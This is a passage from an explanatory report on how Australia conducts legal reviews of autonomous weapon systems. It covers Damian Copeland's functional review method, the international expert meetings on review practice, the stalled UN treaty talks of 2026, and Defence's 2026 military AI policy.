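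Some objections to autonomous weapons fall outside the scope of a weapons review. SafeGround, which coordinates the Australian campaign against these weapons, argues in its pamphlet *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that letting a machine decide who dies crosses a "moral red line", however accurate the machine is. It also warns that these weapons will make wars easier to start and quicker to escalate. A reviewer assesses one weapon for one government, and the test results would not measure the morality of automated killing or the risk of an arms race.

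### Whether better reviews can replace a treaty

The main dispute in Copeland's field is whether states can manage autonomous weapon systems by reviewing them well under existing law or need a treaty with new prohibitions. The organisation Article 36 was an early advocate of new law. It argued that national reviews alone could not deal with growing autonomy and that states needed a specific legal obligation to ensure human control, which reviewers could then apply (Article 36, 2013). In a 2016 briefing, it welcomed wider and more open reviews but again found them insufficient.

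Liivoja explained the reasons for this distrust in a 2024 essay for Articles of War. Only a handful of states appear to carry out reviews, fewer still have published any, and each applies its own reading of international law. Reviews also looked like an excuse for doing nothing else, because the governments that praised them most in the early GGE meetings were the ones most opposed to any binding rules.

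Better review procedures could address some of these complaints. Article 36's summary of work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic lists possible improvements drawn from other fields of regulation. Several resemble Copeland's proposals, such as involving experts from different disciplines, reviewing in phases and reviewing again when new evidence of harm appears. Others go further by making some results public and giving independent bodies a role in enforcement, whereas Copeland's method leaves the state to examine itself.

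Liivoja replies that the choice between reviews and new law is a "false one". A state uses a review to check a weapon against whatever law binds the state, including any future treaty. This may take little effort for a simple device. The treaty ban on anti-personnel mines, for example, has a short definition, and even basic legal advice at the time of purchase may be enough to apply it. An AWS needs a close study of what it can do and how the state intends to use it. If states agreed to ban unpredictable systems, somebody would have to establish whether a given system was predictable. Liivoja argues that without effective national reviews, any new rules would have "negligible" effects.

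This is right, but it shows only that a treaty needs reviews, not that reviews can do without a treaty, and Liivoja does not claim that they can. The campaign group Article 36 had argued something similar in 2013, when it wanted new law to specify what reviewers should look for.

People disagree about whether the existing law is strict enough. A conscientious reviewer applying today's rules might approve, with conditions, an AWS that fires on people if it identified combatants more accurately than soldiers do in tests. SafeGround wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Under that treaty, the same reviewer would have to reject the weapon whatever the test results. Better review methods cannot produce that outcome, because it depends on a rule that does not yet exist.

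Opponents of a broad ban would call that outcome a mistake. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja complain that the GGE has paid little attention to the possible benefits of autonomy. If some AWS would spare civilians, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. A treaty also would not by itself bind a military power that declined to join. Copeland and Sanders argued neither for nor against a treaty in their 2021 articles. They expected that, without one, state practice would gradually shape how existing rules apply.

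The GGE has meanwhile moved towards reviews, a real change from the early suspicion. In 2019 the parties to the weapons convention endorsed a guiding principle that borrows the wording of Article 36 but refers to each state's own obligations, so that states outside the Protocol could accept it. The 2023 GGE report set out what reviewers of these systems should consider, including technical performance, intended use and types of target. It also encouraged states to share good practice, which Britain and Australia have done at expert meetings. These steps create no new duty to publish anything.

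### The talks after November 2026

The GGE's latest mandate, to formulate the elements of a possible instrument by consensus, ran out in 2026. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some participants at an online consultation in January objected that the group's draft treated legal reviews, testing and training as recommendations when they should be obligations.

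Campaigners hoped for progress at the convention's Review Conference in Geneva that November. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and more than 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations.

They did not get them. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements, then an instrument whose legal force was left unsettled. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three in the morning, "negotiate" had become "elaborate",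 and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) confirms the result. States agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and made no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

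Treaty supporters could also use Article 8 of the convention. As Stop Killer Robots explains, it lets a state propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority of the parties (65) agree. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, one more than needed. But saying so in a consultation commits a government to less than voting for a conference that Russia and the United States might refuse to attend.

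## Directing Australia's weapons reviews and sharing practice with other states

While diplomats in Geneva argued about new rules, the ADF had to review autonomous weapons under the existing ones. By March 2024, Copeland was responsible for the ADF's legal reviews as Director, Operations and International Law, according to the author's note under the essay for Articles of War. The note gives Copeland's rank as colonel but doesn't say when the appointment began.

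Article 36 lets each state decide who reviews its weapons. Some states have standing committees, but Buchan points out that a single ministry official can conduct a review, as can a field commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander could review AI, since there may be no engineer to ask. In Australia the reviewers are specialist military lawyers, who have more time to consult engineers and can compare a new weapon with earlier cases.

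### A guide in three parts

Shortly before Copeland's essay appeared, the ADF revised its guide to legal reviews. The guide is internal, so outsiders know it mainly from the short description in the essay.

Part I defines terms, outlines the process and sets out who is responsible for what. Part II, which is new, guides reviewing legal officers through the traditional steps and the analysis that Australia's treaty obligations require. Part III, also new, covers the further analysis needed for emerging technology, including AWS, and builds on the functional review step.

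A legal officer reviewing an ordinary rifle would presumably stop after Part II. If the weapon were a munition that finds its own targets, the officer would go on to Part III and test the targeting functions, perhaps using Copeland's eight elements. Copeland did not claim to have written the guide, but Part III takes its central idea from the doctoral thesis. The idea reached the guide within about a year, which is rare for a doctoral proposal.

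### A trial with no published result

Copeland wrote in the essay that the ADF would trial the functional review step over the next 12 to 24 months. On that timetable, the trial should have ended between March 2025 and March 2026. He didn't name the weapons involved or explain what would count as success. A useful trial would show whether reviewers could get the performance data they needed and whether two lawyers with the same data reached the same finding.

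Defence does not appear to have published any results from the trial. In August 2025, *Australia's Submission to the UN Secretary-General's Report* strongly recommended legal reviews to other states but did not mention it. Early in 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee discussed the revised guide in *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*. The committee's information about the functional review came from RAND Australia, a research organisation, whose quoted description added nothing to Copeland's.

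The committee admitted that it had received "limited evidence" of exactly how Defence ensures compliance, yet it was satisfied that the ADF was complying, which is a generous conclusion. It did recommend that the government make sure its regulation of autonomous systems is fit for purpose and has due regard for IHL.

The missing result matters because Australia is buying these systems now. The committee said the government had committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems. One of them is the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside crewed ones. An air force officer told the committee that it is "semi-autonomous" and always has a person in control, so a functional review might find few targeting functions to test. The Ghost Shark, a long-range undersea vehicle for surveillance and strike, could raise harder questions because radio signals barely penetrate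 seawater, so an operator may be unable to intervene. It is not publicly known whether the ADF used either one in the trial.

There is no public evidence yet that the functional review works in practice. This does not mean the trial failed, because states rarely publish anything about their reviews, and the ADF may have extended the trial or adopted the step without announcing it.

### From 18 points to 30 elements

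Australia has been more open about its review methods, though it was not the first state to share them. According to the UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), fourteen states compared their review processes at a forum in 2015, with some sessions open to academics and industry. That year SIPRI (2015), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argued that states had a strong incentive to cooperate on autonomous weapons because testing them takes so much money and technical skill.

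The Department of Defence convened the first Australian meeting in Sydney on 28–30 March 2023. In *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), an essay for Articles of War, Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski write that preparing for it involved going through every written submission states had made to the GGE between 2013 and 2023, along with some from other participants such as the ICRC. States' positions on legal reviews had hardly developed over that decade of debate.

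The submissions fell into six themes: the nature of the duty to review, the standards that apply to AWS, the relationship with other forms of regulation, transparency, the modifications that require a new review, and the independence of reviewers. These themes led to 18 practical points for discussion. In Sydney, government representatives, academics and people from industry expanded the points into 30 "elements of possible good practice".

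The elements are described as "possible" and are not binding. Sanders and Cavdarski called the list "nascent" and hoped that it would gain authority as more states helped to draft it. Its growth from 18 elements to 30 shows that participants had plenty to add, but not that they agreed on how to review a weapon.

The meeting also identified problems that autonomy creates for existing methods. One was how much a reviewer needs to know about the setting where a weapon will operate, which Copeland's functional review is meant to address. Another was where a legal review ends and everyday legal advice begins, for instance when a unit moves a munition from a desert to a city.

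The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* reports the meeting's conclusion that more transparency and information-sharing were key to getting all states to conduct reviews. Sanders and Cavdarski mention no role for Copeland at this first meeting.

### Sydney again, then Geneva

Copeland chaired the second meeting, which the Directorate of Operations and International Law convened in Sydney on 16–18 April 2024, according to *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024). The experts came from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

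Government experts spent the first day describing how their countries review weapons, including autonomous and AI-enabled ones. The wider discussion covered the definition of key terms, the security of autonomous weapon systems, the role of industry and the need to involve several professions in reviews. Participants also distinguished between reviewing a weapon and reviewing a method of warfare. This distinction matters for AI because software that is harmless in one use can be decisive in an attack in another.

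The University of Queensland published the report, which leaves the elements of good practice to a separate process. Australia then raised the subject at the GGE. A document list from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes an Australian working paper, dated 23 August 2024, on the expert meetings.

The Australian Government held the third meeting in Geneva, where the GGE meets, on 10–11 March 2025. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) names the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security (APILS) as the government's partner. The venue was the Palais des Nations, according to the United Nations' *Expert Meeting on Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Government experts again presented their national practices on the first day. Participants also looked at how the ICRC, civil society and academics were helping states conduct reviews.

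The outcome was another report, which APILS announced on 9 September 2025. Its public record lists the contributors' institutions but not their names. One institution is Article 36 Legal, the firm Copeland helped to direct by 2025, but that does not establish that he attended or wrote any of the report.

### What states can share

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, and Buchan concludes that many of them probably do not meet their duty to review weapons. Meetings like these can help most with that problem, because a government that has never reviewed a weapon can adopt another's definitions, steps and list of experts to consult. States do not have to agree on the source of the duty first. The United States has not joined the Protocol and conducts reviews as a matter of policy, yet its experts could compare methods with Australia's in Sydney.

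Sharing can also build confidence, because a state that explains how it tests an AWS and who can reject it gives other states some reason to think it will not field the weapon carelessly. Australia has contributed to the Legal Reviews Portal, a UN website where states can exchange this kind of information.

Secrecy limits what states can share about their weapons reviews. If a state published a finding that a drone was poor at identifying targets through smoke, an enemy could use smoke to hide from it. States therefore describe their procedures but keep their findings secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a state followed its own procedure or how many errors it was willing to accept. Other reviewers would learn most from a weapon that failed, but defence ministries would probably be least willing to publish such a case.

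The narrow range of states invited in 2024 was another limit. Wolf and colleagues describe a community of "like-minded" states, and these eight had little reason to fear one another's weapons. Confidence would matter more between rivals, but they are also the least likely to share their practice.

Australia could publish more about its weapons reviews without revealing details of any weapon. Defence has already released a review checklist under freedom-of-information law. If it also released Part III of the guide, critics could examine the method without seeing any test results.

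### What Australian policy requires in 2026

In March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence published *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers all Defence uses of AI, from research to decommissioning. The policy requires that the use of AI be lawful and follow principles such as reliability and explainability, and that Defence control the risks in proportion to the possible consequences. It applies to the department, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, has its own framework.

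An identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life. This officer must document and accept the system's risks and limits, and must communicate them before handing the system to the next officer. If tests showed that a munition mistook 2% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones, the policy would require the officer in charge of buying it to include that figure in the handover, and the officer receiving it could not later claim not to have known.

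Staff must seek legal advice on AI in a weapon system "at the earliest opportunity". The lawyers then determine whether the system needs an Article 36 review and at which stages of its life. This fits Copeland's view that lawyers should be involved from design to service. The resemblance doesn't prove that Copeland influenced the policy, which does not mention the functional review and, by its own description, carries out international commitments on military AI that Australia made in 2023 and 2024.

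The policy also paraphrases Article 36 loosely. The treaty requires a state to determine whether the use of a weapon would be *prohibited* in some or all circumstances, but under the policy, the purpose of a review is to ensure that its use is *lawful* in some or all circumstances. Read literally, the policy would allow a weapon that was lawful only in the desert to pass review without anyone having to identify where it was unlawful. This is probably careless drafting, and it can't change Australia's treaty obligation. But the wording is worth correcting, because the main purpose of a functional review is to find out where a weapon becomes unlawful.

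Critics have focused on how Defence will apply the policy. The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) criticises it for relying on testing as a safeguard without explaining how Defence will test military AI, which can behave unpredictably in the field. The policy also has little on monitoring, resources or reporting, whereas Britain has appointed responsible AI officers across its defence ministry and published a progress report. The article rightly praises the commitment to legal reviews as one that few states have made, but the commitment was not new for Australia. Both the treaty and Australia's own 2020 instruction already required reviews.

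A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes the problem as a commander might face it. An ally's software recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94, and the commander has ninety seconds to decide. The commander asks whether to apply the ally's standard or Australia's, but published Australian doctrine does not answer that question.

This software recommends a target but does not attack it, so lawyers might not treat it as a weapon. The article proposes that Defence decide when such systems need another review in service, for example after someone updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. It cites Copeland's thesis as part of the scholarly debate on this question. The 2026 policy covers the whole life cycle, not only acquisition, but it sets no definite trigger for another review. Somebody therefore has to notice that a software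 update matters before anyone can ask a lawyer about it.

The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) calls for audits of important AI-assisted decisions and for points at which the software must wait for human review. These are reasonable proposals for improving how commanders use AI, but the article wrongly describes Article 36 as requiring informed human judgement in targeting. Article 36 requires a review of the weapon, and a state could comply with it fully and still have commanders who approve whatever the software recommends.

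### Roles since 2024

Copeland is recorded as director in March 2024 and as chair of the Sydney meeting in April. On 21 November 2024, Copeland spoke for APILS at the webinar that launched *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The webinar announcement gives Copeland's affiliation but no job title. Vanessa Wood, Australia's ambassador for arms control, gave the opening remarks, and the panel included lawyers from the ICRC and SIPRI. Liivoja and Sanders, Copeland's former co-authors at Queensland, also appeared for APILS, which had taken over publishing their podcast, Law and the Future of War, after July 2024.

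In 2025 Assaad's podcast introduced Copeland as a director of Article 36 Legal. It is not clear whether Copeland still held the military directorship by then, and no public record from 2026 appears to settle the question. Copeland's University of Queensland profile is headed "Dr Damian Copeland" but still describes the doctorate as unfinished, three years after ANU awarded it, so its description of Copeland as a senior research fellow and serving Army lawyer may also be out of date.

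Copeland also teaches a self-paced online course, which the HADR Institute advertises for $1,250 on *Article 36 basic*, an undated page that mentions the book. The page describes Copeland as an "Article 36 Legal Expert", which could refer to the firm or the subject. The course covers the traditional review and includes an example of a finished report and case studies. The published syllabus does not include the functional review.
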